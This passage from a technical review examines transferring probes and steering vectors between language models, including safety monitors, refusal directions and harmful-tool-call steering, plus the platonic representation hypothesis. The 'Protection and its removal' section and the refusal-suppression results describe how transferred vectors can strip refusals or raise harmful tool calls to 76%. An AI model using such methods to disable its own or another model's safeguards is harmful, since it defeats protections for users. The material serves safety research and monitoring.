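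The gap is widest for "unknown", the concept from the earlier "I don't know" experiments. Each model answered 4,000 factual questions six times each, and a question was labelled unknown if none of the six answers was correct. The steering effect is the rise in "I don't know" answers on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts. No classification rule was set for this concept in advance, but by the same thresholds, four of the six pairs would count as transferring the probe but not the steering.

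The steering figures for "unknown" may even be too high, because random directions also made the models abstain more often. The vector from Llama raised abstention in Qwen by 12 percentage points, compared with 30 for the native vector and 9 for a random direction. After subtracting the random direction's effect from both, the transferred vector keeps about 14% of the native effect instead of 40%. Across the six pairs, the same correction lowers the range from 30–79% to roughly 14–71%.

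The models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Disagreement should also hurt the transferred probes, which kept at least 89% when tested against the target's own labels.

### How the scoring and the fit favour probes

The native probes' AUROCs were already close to the maximum of 1, which hides some of the loss from transfer. Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97. If its scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the two classes' means are 2.66 standard deviations apart. If transfer removes a third of this separation, the AUROC falls only to about 0.895, so the probe still keeps 84% of its advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

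When Sadeghi and Becker recalculated their results in terms of separation, the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65 to 79% of it. They still did better than steering in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all six for truthfulness. The probes for "unknown", where the native probes were further from the ceiling, kept 82 to 92% and did better than steering in all six comparisons. But a share of separation and a share of a steering effect are different quantities, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning.

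The way the maps are fitted also favours probes. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the two models' hidden states on neutral text, one text per row, with their averages subtracted. The transferred probe is $N^\top w$, where $N$ is the ridge map from B to A. Writing out $N$ gives

$$N^\top w = (X_B^\top X_B + \alpha I)^{-1} X_B^\top (X_A w).$$

The vector $X_A w$ holds the scores of A's probe on the neutral texts. The right-hand side is the ridge regression solution for predicting those scores from B's hidden states. Transferring the probe is thus the same as training a new probe in B to reproduce A's scores, and errors in predicting the rest of A's hidden state don't matter.

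A steering vector has no such advantage, because all of its thousands of entries are added to B, and any wrong component counts toward the limit on side effects. The fit also captures only which hidden states occur together, not how B's later layers respond when the vector is added.

Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which were much less accurate on texts about the concepts than on neutral text. The maps explained 13 to 26% of the variance on texts about truthfulness and 23 to 47% on texts about sentiment, and steering also kept less of its effect for truthfulness. No experiment varied the maps' accuracy on these texts, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better map would recover.

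But a close fit doesn't guarantee a useful effect. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M whose predictions had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true hidden states, after scaling. They inserted mapped states into the larger model while it answered questions that require several steps of reasoning. Without them, the larger model's output contained the right answer 8.8% of the time. Adding a small amount of the mapped state gave 9.3%, a difference within the noise. Replacing the model's own states with mapped ones gave 0.3%, or 0.8% after correcting the mapped states' length.

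This was a harder test than steering because it replaced whole hidden states instead of adding one direction. The small model may also have had little useful information to pass on, since the larger model found the answer only 8.3% of the time when the small model wrote that information out as text. Chen and colleagues successfully ran the later layers of one GPT-2 model on mapped states from another, so the damage may be specific to this map. Zhang and Xin trained it on states scaled to length one.

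### What happens under the wrong transfer rule

Sadeghi and Becker also swapped the two transfer rules, sending probes forward through the map and steering vectors through the transpose of the reverse map. They found that the gap is not due to one rule simply being better than the other.

Under the steering rule, probes transferred into Gemma kept at most 17% of the native probe's above-chance performance, and one fell below chance. Probes transferred into Llama and Qwen kept 62 to 87%. Gemma's mean differences stopped working as steering vectors in Llama and Qwen when they were mapped with the probe rule. Their effects ranged from 7% of the native effect to 13% in the wrong direction, compared with 62 to 81% under the correct rule.

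Gemma's mean differences are poor probes in Gemma, and they stay poor when the probe rule transfers them to Llama and Qwen. When the steering rule transfers them, they detect the concept about as well as the target's own mean differences. Across all twelve comparisons, a mean difference's AUROC after transfer by the probe rule correlated at 0.98 with its AUROC in the source. After transfer by the steering rule, its AUROC correlated at 0.95 with that of the target's own mean difference. Both correlations depend heavily on the contrast between Gemma and the other two models.

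The two rules are identical when the map is a rotation. A rotation transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the two sentiment pairs into Gemma, it kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for ridge regression. This suggests that Gemma's hidden states relate to those of the other models partly by stretching, which a rotation cannot reproduce. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotation, so their results don't show whether it would have narrowed the gap.

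A transferred vector can also steer without pointing toward the native one. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but they produced about 70% of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie in directions that are useful for neither detecting nor steering sentiment, so a transferred vector can miss those directions without losing much of the effect.

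### Probes that transfer without a fitted map

Probes can also transfer well between families using a separate method. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each hidden state by its angles to the hidden states of several hundred anchor texts, much as Kim and Han do for steering vectors. They join the states from all layers before computing the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. A probe trained on one model's list of angles then works on another's without a fitted map.

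The source for each target was the other model whose probe transferred best in testing. On average, the transferred probes kept 91% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC for identifying the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, 85% for detecting unsafe replies, and 88% for predicting whether a mathematics solution would turn out correct. Ordinary probes copied between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, performed at chance.

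Some transfers failed even though the target's own probe worked. Transferred probes for mathematical correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.52 in GPT-OSS-20B, where a native probe reached about 0.79. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, every probe transferred into Llama 3.2 3B was near chance. That model was the least accurate on these questions, and Bakker and Louizos found that probes generally transferred better into models that answered more questions correctly. One explanation is that the transferred probes detect which answer the model is about to give, which identifies the correct answer only if the model is usually right.

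They did not try to steer. Sudakov and colleagues used their layer maps to transfer both a hallucination probe and a steering vector. They report that the learned map worked better than simpler ones for both, but they do not compare how much performance each lost in the transfer.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a much larger gap for deception. Using angles to shared texts, probes trained on one model family detected lies in two others with an average AUROC of 0.93. Adding the deception direction to a model that was answering honestly never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a lying model never produced the truth. But most of the lies came from a roleplay prompt, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so the probe may have detected the type of prompt rather than the lies. When the source and target also used different kinds of prompt, the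 AUROC fell to 0.82. Adding the direction made the output incoherent, which suggests the steering was too strong. With so few attempts and no limit on side effects, the result doesn't show that deception cannot be steered.

### Why small models seemed to tell a different story

The forum study whose CKA scores appeared earlier, which covered models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, found probe transfer between families too weak to be useful. Its author fitted linear maps on 10,000 general texts and transferred probes for three yes-or-no tasks. Between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy was about 71% for recognising sports news, 64% for toxicity and near 50%, or chance, for sentiment. Within the Llama family, from 1 to 3 billion parameters, the transferred probes reached 97% for sports and about 75% for sentiment, compared with 98.6% and 86% for native probes.

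This seems to conflict directly with Sadeghi and Becker, who also transferred sentiment probes between Gemma and Qwen and kept about 91% of their performance. But another result in the forum study suggests a problem with how it paired the two families' hidden states. In a next-token prediction test, the probe on Gemma was right 67% of the time and the probe on Qwen 75%. If both had been tested at the same positions in the same texts, they would have to agree at least 42% of the time ($67 + 75 - 100 = 42$), but the study gives the best possible agreement as 10%.

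The most likely explanation is that the two models' hidden states came from different points in the text, which can easily happen when tokenizers differ. If the author fitted the maps for the three tasks on these mismatched pairs, the maps would transfer badly no matter how similar the models were. The same error would lower the CKA scores between families, but it would not affect the Llama models, which share a tokenizer. Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by pairing the hidden states at the last token of each text.

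The forum study also measured accuracy, a stricter test than AUROC. If a transferred probe gives every positive review a score of 5 and every negative one a score of 3, its ranking is perfect and its AUROC is 1. But if the threshold is still 0, it labels every review positive and is right half the time. A map fitted on general text can easily shift scores in this way on short film reviews. That difference in text cannot explain the result on the sports task, where a map fitted on the task's own texts did no better than chance while the general map reached 71%, so the fitting may have been unstable.

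Model size may matter too, but more for the target than for the source. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for the correct answers to exam questions from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, close to the native probe's 0.96. In the reverse direction, transfer was near chance, but the small model's own probe reached only 0.68. Sentiment and news topics are much easier for a small model than exam questions, so badly paired hidden states are a more convincing explanation for the forum result than a weak target.

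## Can safety interventions be moved from one model to another?

Researchers have moved safety interventions between quite different models, and the transferred interventions often work nearly as well as ones built for the target model. A steering direction from Llama 3.1 8B reduced harmful tool calls in Llama 3.1 70B from 48% of responses to 13%, and directions from language models made image generators produce far fewer unsafe pictures. But the researchers still had to tune the steering on each target model, and finding a new direction in that model is often just as easy as transferring one.

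Researchers hope to develop a safety intervention once, in a small model they know well, and transfer it to later models. Each new model now needs its own. Sudakov and colleagues point out that rebuilding such tools becomes a greater burden as developers release models faster. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), from Anthropic, describes the same problem for probes that monitor a model while it runs, because each new model requires new labels and nobody knows in advance how well the new probe will work.

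Transfer is easier when one model is a direct descendant of the other. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in a distilled reasoning model and a chat model as in the base model both models came from, even though further training had rotated the safety direction by up to 35 degrees. However, a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that merely sound harmful.

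According to Bello and colleagues, the early attempt by Oozeer and colleagues used a mainly nonlinear map learned from the same data as the steering vectors. Such a map may simply reproduce the target model's own steering vector, so it matters what data the more recent studies used to fit their maps.

### Harmful tool calls in a larger sibling

A language model connected to tools, such as a company's personnel records, can refuse a request in words and still issue the call that carries it out. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for a direction that controls such calls. They gave three small models requests that involved discrimination, invasion of privacy, deception or manipulation, sampled four responses to each, and had other language models judge which responses contained a harmful call. For each language, they then computed

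$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)\, h_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at the end of prompt $i$, $z_i$ is the fraction of its four responses with a harmful call, and $\bar z$ is the average fraction over the $N$ prompts. Prompts that often led to harmful calls get a positive weight and the others a negative one. The steering vector is the sum over five languages, and subtracting it should make harmful calls rarer.

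They moved the vector to a larger model in the same family by fitting a ridge map between the first 256 principal components of the two models. They used 1,024 tool-use prompts, all harmless, so the map could not simply reproduce the larger model's own direction. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful calls and in accuracy on 914 ordinary tasks that require a tool.

| Source and target | Harmful calls, unsteered | Change, transferred vector | Change, native vector | Ordinary tasks, transferred vector |
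|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 48.4% | −35.2 | −29.9 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 18.6% | −7.7 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | 1.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The larger Qwen model made no relevant calls in 340 practice responses, so Bonás and colleagues had no calls to use in tuning a protective strength. In Ministral, the native vector looks weak because it was tuned to a quarter of the transferred vector's strength. At equal strength, the native vector reduced harmful calls by 10.5 points but lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 3.4 points.

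The transferred vectors barely reduced accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks. At the strengths selected during tuning, accuracy changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points, even with vectors meant to increase harmful calls. These tasks were all in English, and the researchers had already ruled out strengths that lowered accuracy by more than five points on practice tasks.

The absolute size of the protective effect depends on which model judges the responses. Claude and Grok disagreed on 59% of the 952 responses from the larger Llama that contained a candidate call. The reduction was 38.6 points by Claude's verdicts and 12.4 points by Grok's. The relative reductions were much closer, at 72% and 68%.

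Random directions changed the rate of harmful calls by at most 1.6 points, but other controls had effects closer to that of the transferred vector. A direction based on whether the model made any tool call, harmful or not, reduced harmful calls by 28.4 points in Llama and 10.3 in Ministral. Even a direction computed from shuffled labels reduced them by 17.6 points in Llama. The transferred vector therefore seems to control whether the model acts on this kind of request more than whether it recognises harm.

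Instructing the larger models to refuse unethical requests reduced harmful calls more than steering did. The figures in the table come from prompts without this instruction. With the instruction and no steering, harmful calls fell to 4.4% in the larger Llama and 0.8% in the larger Ministral, compared with 13.0% and 10.9% for the transferred vectors. Steering might still help when combined with the instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction alone left harmful calls at 54%, and adding the model's own vector lowered them to 17%. Bonás and colleagues do not report this combination for the larger models.

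The successful transfers also don't fit the earlier pattern in Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score, which measures how much of a vector remains after the map shrinks it. The 256 components hold only 42% of the squared length of Llama's vector and 59% of Ministral's, so coverage is at most 0.65 and 0.77. Refusal vectors with coverage below 0.8 had recovered almost none of their effect, yet these two vectors worked. The part the map discarded may have mattered little to behaviour, in which case the 0.8 threshold doesn't apply to every concept.

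### Refusal in models without attention

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) moved refusal directions from two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, into models with different architectures. Their main target was Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. Transformers use attention to draw directly on earlier tokens, while a state-space model reads text from left to right and updates a running state with each new token.

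The transfer worked fairly well as a defence. When Falcon-Mamba answered prompts designed to get around its refusals, adding Llama's direction lowered the attacks' success rate from 97.0% to 28.5%, and adding Mistral's lowered it to 29.5%. Vectors transferred the other way, from Falcon-Mamba to the transformers, helped little. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to where they added the vectors rather than to a failure of the map.

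The full defence uses a detector to turn on steering only for prompts that look harmful. With Falcon-Mamba's own direction, this cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 98% to 5%. The detector also reduced the model's refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful from 86% to 12%. But steering added no protection over a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector. In a direct comparison, both versions stopped every attack and refused nearly half of a difficult set of harmless prompts.

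Bosco and Srinivasan also warn that a high cosine between the transferred direction and the target's own refusal direction does not by itself show that the transfer succeeded. When they sent random directions from the source model through their ridge maps, the results had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction.

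The map itself creates this similarity. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted it on harmful and harmless prompts, so the contrast between the two is one of the strongest patterns in the data, and ridge regression favours strong patterns. Suppose the map multiplies the component along the refusal direction by 38 and leaves the other 4,095 components unchanged. A random direction with equal components everywhere then comes out with a cosine of

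$$\frac{38}{\sqrt{38^2 + 4095}} \approx 0.51 .$$

Geometric similarity alone therefore proves little. Some of these mapped random directions also affect behaviour, which makes them unreliable as controls.

Bosco and Srinivasan therefore tested whether suppressing the transferred direction stopped the target from refusing harmful requests. As a control, they suppressed a mapped random direction, after removing the part of it that lay along the target's refusal direction. In Falcon-Mamba, suppressing Llama's direction raised harmful answers from 10.5% to 36.5%, compared with 41.5% for Falcon-Mamba's own direction and 9.0% for the control. The transferred direction raised harmful answers more than the control did in all six transfers between transformers and state-space models. The effect was less specific to the refusal direction in RWKV-6, another model without attention, where the control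 raised harmful answers from 3% to 32% and the transferred direction raised them to 55%.

These tests show that the transferred direction controls refusal, but not that it came from the source model. The control lacks the component that a flexible map could have taken from the target. To address this, Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the test in Falcon-Mamba with a rotation, and harmful answers rose to 44.0%. They argue that a rotation cannot create the target's direction. But a rotation can turn any one direction onto any other, and they fitted theirs on the same kind of contrast that defines refusal.

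A transferred probe also did well or badly on the same categories of harm as the target model's own probe. Any map that reproduces that probe would give this result. A map fitted only on harmless text would be a better test.

### Safer image and video generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a steering vector in each of three language models by taking the mean difference in activations between safe and unsafe image descriptions over 1,000 pairs. The descriptions in each pair share nearly the same scene and differ only in the unsafe element. The researchers then used 27,000 harmless texts to fit a map from each language model's last layer to the text encoder of an image generator, and added the transferred vector to every token of the prompt.

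The table shows the percentage of images that at least one of two automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, over 4,703 prompts that tend to produce such images. The number in parentheses is the FID, which measures how far images generated from harmless captions differ from a reference set; higher is worse. The transferred vectors come from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Vector | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
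|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 (29.2) | 28.6 (34.5) | 38.4 (31.5) | 30.4 (31.7) |
| Native | 8.5 (35.3) | 9.6 (43.5) | 16.3 (34.6) | 9.1 (42.1) |
| Transferred, ridge | 11.0 (35.5) | 12.4 (42.4) | 17.1 (33.9) | 10.5 (42.2) |
| Transferred, rotation | 3.8 (34.4) | 3.5 (49.1) | 8.7 (43.1) | 0.2 (73.5) |
| Random | 28.1 (31.8) | 29.9 (36.6) | 22.2 (42.1) | 17.1 (45.8) |

With ridge regression, the transferred vector achieved 85 to 96% of the native vector's reduction, with about the same loss of image quality. This is the clearest success among these studies because the map was fitted without unsafe examples, so it could not have learned the target's own direction from them.

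The rotation appears to reduce unsafe images more than the native vector does, but in three of the four generators it also did more damage to harmless images. In Z-Image-Turbo, the FID more than doubled. Random vectors also reduced unsafe images in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo while making harmless ones worse, so part of the apparent protection in those two models is probably image damage. The two Flux models provide better evidence, because random vectors had almost no effect on their unsafe images. In Flux1-Schnell, the rotation did better than the native vector on both measures, but on a second set of 1,000 prompts, 7.6% of its images were flagged, compared with 4.0% for the native vector.

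Poppi and colleagues also tested a much simpler safety vector, made by encoding a list of the six unsafe categories with the generator's own text encoder. It roughly halved the share of unsafe images in Flux1-Schnell and lowered it to 17.9% in Flux1-Dev, but had almost no effect in the other two generators.

Larger source models did not give stronger protection. In Flux1-Schnell, vectors from larger Llama and Mistral models preserved image quality better but left more unsafe images, while Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters gave nearly the same results. This supports developing the intervention in a small model.

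The method also worked in a video generator, Wan2.2, where the detectors flagged about 7% of videos at the highest steering strength. The reported comparison figure of about 75% comes from applying the vector in reverse rather than from the unsteered generator. For both images and videos, the vector changes only the encoded prompt, so the generator itself can still produce unsafe material.

### Protection and its removal

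A linear map that can transfer a protective steering vector can also transfer one that removes the protection, because reversing the input vector reverses the output. All three studies acknowledge that their methods have harmful uses. When Bonás and colleagues transferred vectors to larger models, the largest effect was an increase in harmful calls, from zero to 76% of responses in Qwen3.5 27B.

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that most attackers could not use their method because it requires access to a model's internals. They add that anyone with a model's published weights has this access and could use the method to remove the model's refusals. Effective tools for doing this to transformers already exist, so the method adds risk mainly for newer architectures that lack such tools. Anyone who runs the model with the same access can also switch off a protective vector, because the vector does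 not change the weights.

### Transfer compared with a fresh start

Many protections can be rebuilt in the target model without new labels. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model that reads it, so the same labelled prompts can define a direction in any model. Poppi and colleagues could compute a native vector by running their 1,000 pairs through the generator's text encoder, without generating any images. The transfer required running 27,000 texts through both models. The advantage of transfer is that a laboratory could share a safety vector without sharing the unsafe material used to create it.

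Transfer could save more work when the labels depend on what the model does, as with harmful tool calls, because without transfer someone has to sample and judge hundreds of responses from each new model. Bonás and colleagues still did some of this work. They used judged responses from each larger model to choose the layer, and ran harmful requests on that model to choose the steering strength.

A model that rarely misbehaves provides few examples for computing a native vector, so a transferred vector may work better. In Qwen3.5 27B, the transferred vector raised harmful calls by 76.0 points and the native vector by only 0.9, though the native vector was applied at half the strength. In Llama 3.1 70B, which misbehaved much more often, the native vector had the larger effect at equal strength, at 45.8 points against 27.5. If the vectors' protective effects follow the same pattern, a less careful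 small model could be a useful source of vectors for a more careful large one.

Transfer can also help when labels are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan used the same small set of labelled prompts to compute a native direction in Falcon-Mamba and to fit a map that transfers Llama's direction into it. They tested both directions as detectors of a kind of harm that was not in the set. With thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful ones and the native direction caught 62.8%. The advantage disappeared on kinds of harm that the labelled prompts covered.

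Training a new detector for each model, instead of transferring one, is also becoming easier to plan. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* covers 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels for each. The lowest error a probe can reach falls predictably as models grow, and additional labels reduce the error faster in larger models. A developer can therefore estimate how many labels a new probe will need before collecting them. For steering, Bosco and Srinivasan recommend estimating the refusal direction again in each new architecture. They estimate it from what a layer is about to add to the hidden state, because directions estimated from the hidden state itself tended to make the models' output degenerate.

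## Do successful transfers show that networks converge on the same representations?

Successful transfers show that a linear map can relate the hidden states of many networks, at least along the directions tested. Convergence is the further claim that networks become more alike as they improve, and the evidence for it is disputed. Language models from different developers arrange words in similar ways, but in the largest comparison, this similarity stopped increasing as models got larger than about a billion parameters.

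### The platonic hypothesis and its revision

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a network that learns enough from either images or text should arrive at the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only by its shadows. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

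Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether they place the same items close together. Using a set of captioned pictures, they listed the pictures nearest to a given one in a vision model and the captions nearest to its caption in a language model, then measured what fraction of the listed pictures had their captions in the other list. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the overlap peaked at 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

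Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised contrastive learner, a network that learns to tell things that occur together from random pairs. At its optimum, the inner product of two vectors depends only on how often the two things co-occur:

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + \text{constant}.$$

If dogs and leashes appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, the inner product of their representations is $\log 8$, or about 2.1, plus a constant. This holds whether the network learns from photographs or sentences, provided that every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence. But real captions leave out most of a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues themselves.

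Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two biases in such comparisons. Wider networks get higher CKA scores even if their hidden states are unrelated, because the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of width to the number of examples. Deeper networks get higher scores because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so they can seem to converge when they do not.

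To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only similarity above what shuffled pairs usually reach. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian hypothesis and said it "refines rather than refutes" the platonic one.

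The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that when similarity is scored by the best match over layers, the chance level rises with the number of directions a model actually uses, so subtracting that level can remove a real trend. Among the first Llama models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's hidden states alone. When they compared models at a fixed depth, the trend kept its sign after correction. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

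*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap fell sharply on larger sets of examples, and concluded that text and image representations share coarse structure but differ in fine detail. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the test itself. Comparing a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions as the set grows. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a dog may be other dogs, but among a million they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose.

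Steering transfers that work across many different texts require more than the two models agreeing on which representations are neighbours. Suppose one model arranges ages along a straight line and another along a half-circle. Every age has the same neighbours in both, even in the same order. But the direction toward older ages is constant along the line, while along the half-circle it gradually turns and has reversed by the end, so no single vector could make the second model's output older from every starting point. Most successful transfers are between two language models, however, and the dispute about convergence is mainly about language and vision.

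### Three claims of different strength

Two networks can have "the same representations" in three senses. The linear claim is that some affine map turns one network's hidden states into the other's. The rotation claim is that this map only needs to rotate the states and scale them all by the same factor, which preserves all angles and relative lengths. The causal claim is that matching directions also play the same role in both networks, so steering toward a concept has the same effects in each.

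A steering experiment tests only part of the claim that networks converge on the same representations. If a mapped vector from Gemma 2 2B makes Gemma 2 9B write German, the map has carried that one direction well enough to produce the expected main effect. This doesn't show how well the map would carry other directions, or whether steering has the same side effects in both models.

### The argument from universal features

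Bello and colleagues argue for the linear claim from a universal set of features. Each feature has a direction in one large space, and a text $x$ corresponds to a point $u(x)$ in that space: the sum of the directions of its active features, each multiplied by its strength. Every model stores a linear projection of this point,

$$h_A(x) = P_A\,u(x) + b_A, \qquad h_B(x) = P_B\,u(x) + b_B .$$

To get from A to B, one undoes A's projection and applies B's:

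$$h_B(x) \approx P_B P_A^{+}\,\big(h_A(x) - b_A\big) + b_B ,$$

where $P_A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, the matrix that undoes $P_A$ as far as possible. This is an affine map.

The qualifier "as far as possible" is needed because the universal space has more dimensions than either model, so A may not store everything B uses. Suppose the space has three coordinates, and A stores the first and second while B stores the second and third. A's hidden state then contains the second coordinate but not the third. The map is exact only if A stores every coordinate that B uses, or if the coordinates A discards are linear functions of those it keeps.

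The argument also assumes that both models activate the same features at the same strength. Suppose both models use the directions $(1,0)$ for "red", $(0,1)$ for "vehicle" and $(1,1)$ for "fire engine", but B activates "fire engine" twice as strongly as A does. A matrix that leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ unchanged also leaves $(1,1)$ unchanged, but B's hidden state for a fire engine is $(2,2)$, so no linear map can match all three. Such conflicts can arise easily because a model has far more features than dimensions, and differences in what two models know about a topic would produce them.

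Bello and colleagues state their hypothesis for models with the same training data and tokenizer. Vectors also transfer between models from different developers that share neither, so these conditions are stricter than transfer requires. This supports the claim that a linear map can relate different models' representations, but it doesn't confirm that universal features explain why.

Their direct evidence for that explanation comes from sparse autoencoders for the two Gemma 2 models. An autoencoder's decoder has one direction per feature. If both models project the same features, a single matrix should convert one decoder's directions into the other's. They fitted this matrix by least squares and found a lower error than for random matrices of the same size.

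The comparison pairs features by their position in the list, so feature 500 of one autoencoder is matched with feature 500 of the other. There is no reason to expect separately trained autoencoders to order their features the same way. The fit could still beat random matrices if, for example, the real directions in each autoencoder lean toward a common average, because the matrix can map one average to the other without matching any individual feature. Shuffling one of the lists would test this. If the error stayed the same, the fit would not be evidence of shared features. Pairing features that respond to the same texts before fitting would be a better test of the hypothesis.

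### What training on prediction guarantees

There is another argument for the linear claim, which needs no universal features. The difference between two tokens' scores, each an inner product of the final hidden state and an output vector, is the difference between their log-probabilities. Let each row of $U_A$ be the output vector of one token in model A minus that of a fixed reference token, and define $U_B$ in the same way. If A and B give the same probabilities for every text $x$, then

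$$U_A\,h_A(x) = U_B\,h_B(x),$$

where $h$ is the final state after normalisation. As long as the rows of $U_B$ span B's whole space, one can solve for B's state:

$$h_B(x) = (U_B^\top U_B)^{-1} U_B^\top U_A\,h_A(x).$$

The matrix that multiplies $h_A(x)$ is the same for all texts, so two models with identical predictions must have linearly related final states, regardless of what their earlier layers compute.

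The derivation does not require this matrix to be a rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that next-token prediction determines hidden states at best up to an invertible linear map. Multiplying every final state by an invertible matrix $G$ and every output vector by $G^{-\top}$ can greatly change the angles between states, but it leaves every prediction the same because the two multiplications cancel, as they do between steering vectors and probes.

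A good linear fit near the output may show only that two models make similar predictions, which benchmark scores already suggest. The guarantee doesn't extend to the middle layers, where experimenters usually steer, so a successful transfer there is more informative.

### When a rotation is enough

The rotation claim has an exact condition. Let the rows of $X$ be one model's vectors for a list of words, minus their average, and let $Y$ hold the other model's vectors for the same words. The table of all their inner products is $XX^\top$ for one model and $YY^\top$ for the other. A rotation $Q$ and a scale $c$ with $Y = c\,XQ^\top$ exist exactly when

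$$YY^\top = c^2\,XX^\top .$$

If an orthogonal matrix $Q$ maps one set of vectors to the other, the two sets have the same inner products, because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Conversely, if the inner products match, so do all lengths and angles, and the two sets can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

This small example omits the subtraction of the average. Suppose model A represents "dog" as $(1,0)$ and "puppy" as $(0.8,0.6)$, while model B represents them as $(0,2)$ and $(-1.2,1.6)$. In A, the inner products are 1 for "dog" with itself, 0.8 for "dog" with "puppy" and 1 for "puppy" with itself. In B, they are 4, 3.2 and 4, four times as large, so a quarter turn and a doubling of all lengths convert A's vectors into B's. If B's first coordinate were doubled, "puppy" would become $(-2.4,1.6)$ and its inner product with itself would rise to 8.32. The two sets of inner products would no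 longer be proportional, so no rotation combined with uniform scaling could convert A's vectors into B's.

CKA measures how close two tables come to this condition. With $K_A$ and $K_B$ as the centred tables, it is the cosine between them,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|},$$

and equals 1 only if they are proportional. Murphy and Brostow applied it to tables of cosines between Jacobian lens vectors, in a version that corrects for width and at fixed relative depths. Neither of the biases that Gröger and colleagues describe should therefore inflate their scores much. The late-layer CKA of 0.78 between families compares with 0.64 for output word vectors alone and 0.002 with shuffled words.

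Murphy and Brostow removed from each model's table whatever its own output vectors could predict. What remained still agreed across families, at 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late ones. Within a family, late-layer similarity to other families rose by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, but most of that rise occurred below a billion parameters. Larger models had nearly the same similarity to other families, though Gemma 3 scored somewhat lower than the rest, at 0.66 to 0.71. These results are evidence of similarity, but they give little support to the idea that further scaling brings models closer together.

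For lens vectors, the rotation claim and the causal claim are nearly the same. A small push along one word's lens vector changes another word's score in proportion to the inner product of the two vectors, so the table of inner products predicts the side effects of steering. If two models' tables were proportional, steering both models toward the same word would have the same relative effects on all other words. The CKA of 0.78 is well below the 1 that proportional tables would give. The measured side effects of steering each model with its own vectors agreed even less, with a rank correlation of about 0.45.

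Murphy and Brostow partly explain why a rotation does so well. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before each layer reads it. Stretching the hidden state along one direction would change the result of this rescaling, so among linear changes of coordinates, essentially only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the model's behaviour. This makes the angles within each model meaningful, but it doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalisation in a small image classifier with a function that acts on each entry separately, a rotation did no worse relative to the best linear map than it had before. They suggest that the platonic hypothesis explains why the angles match, but leave testing this to future work.

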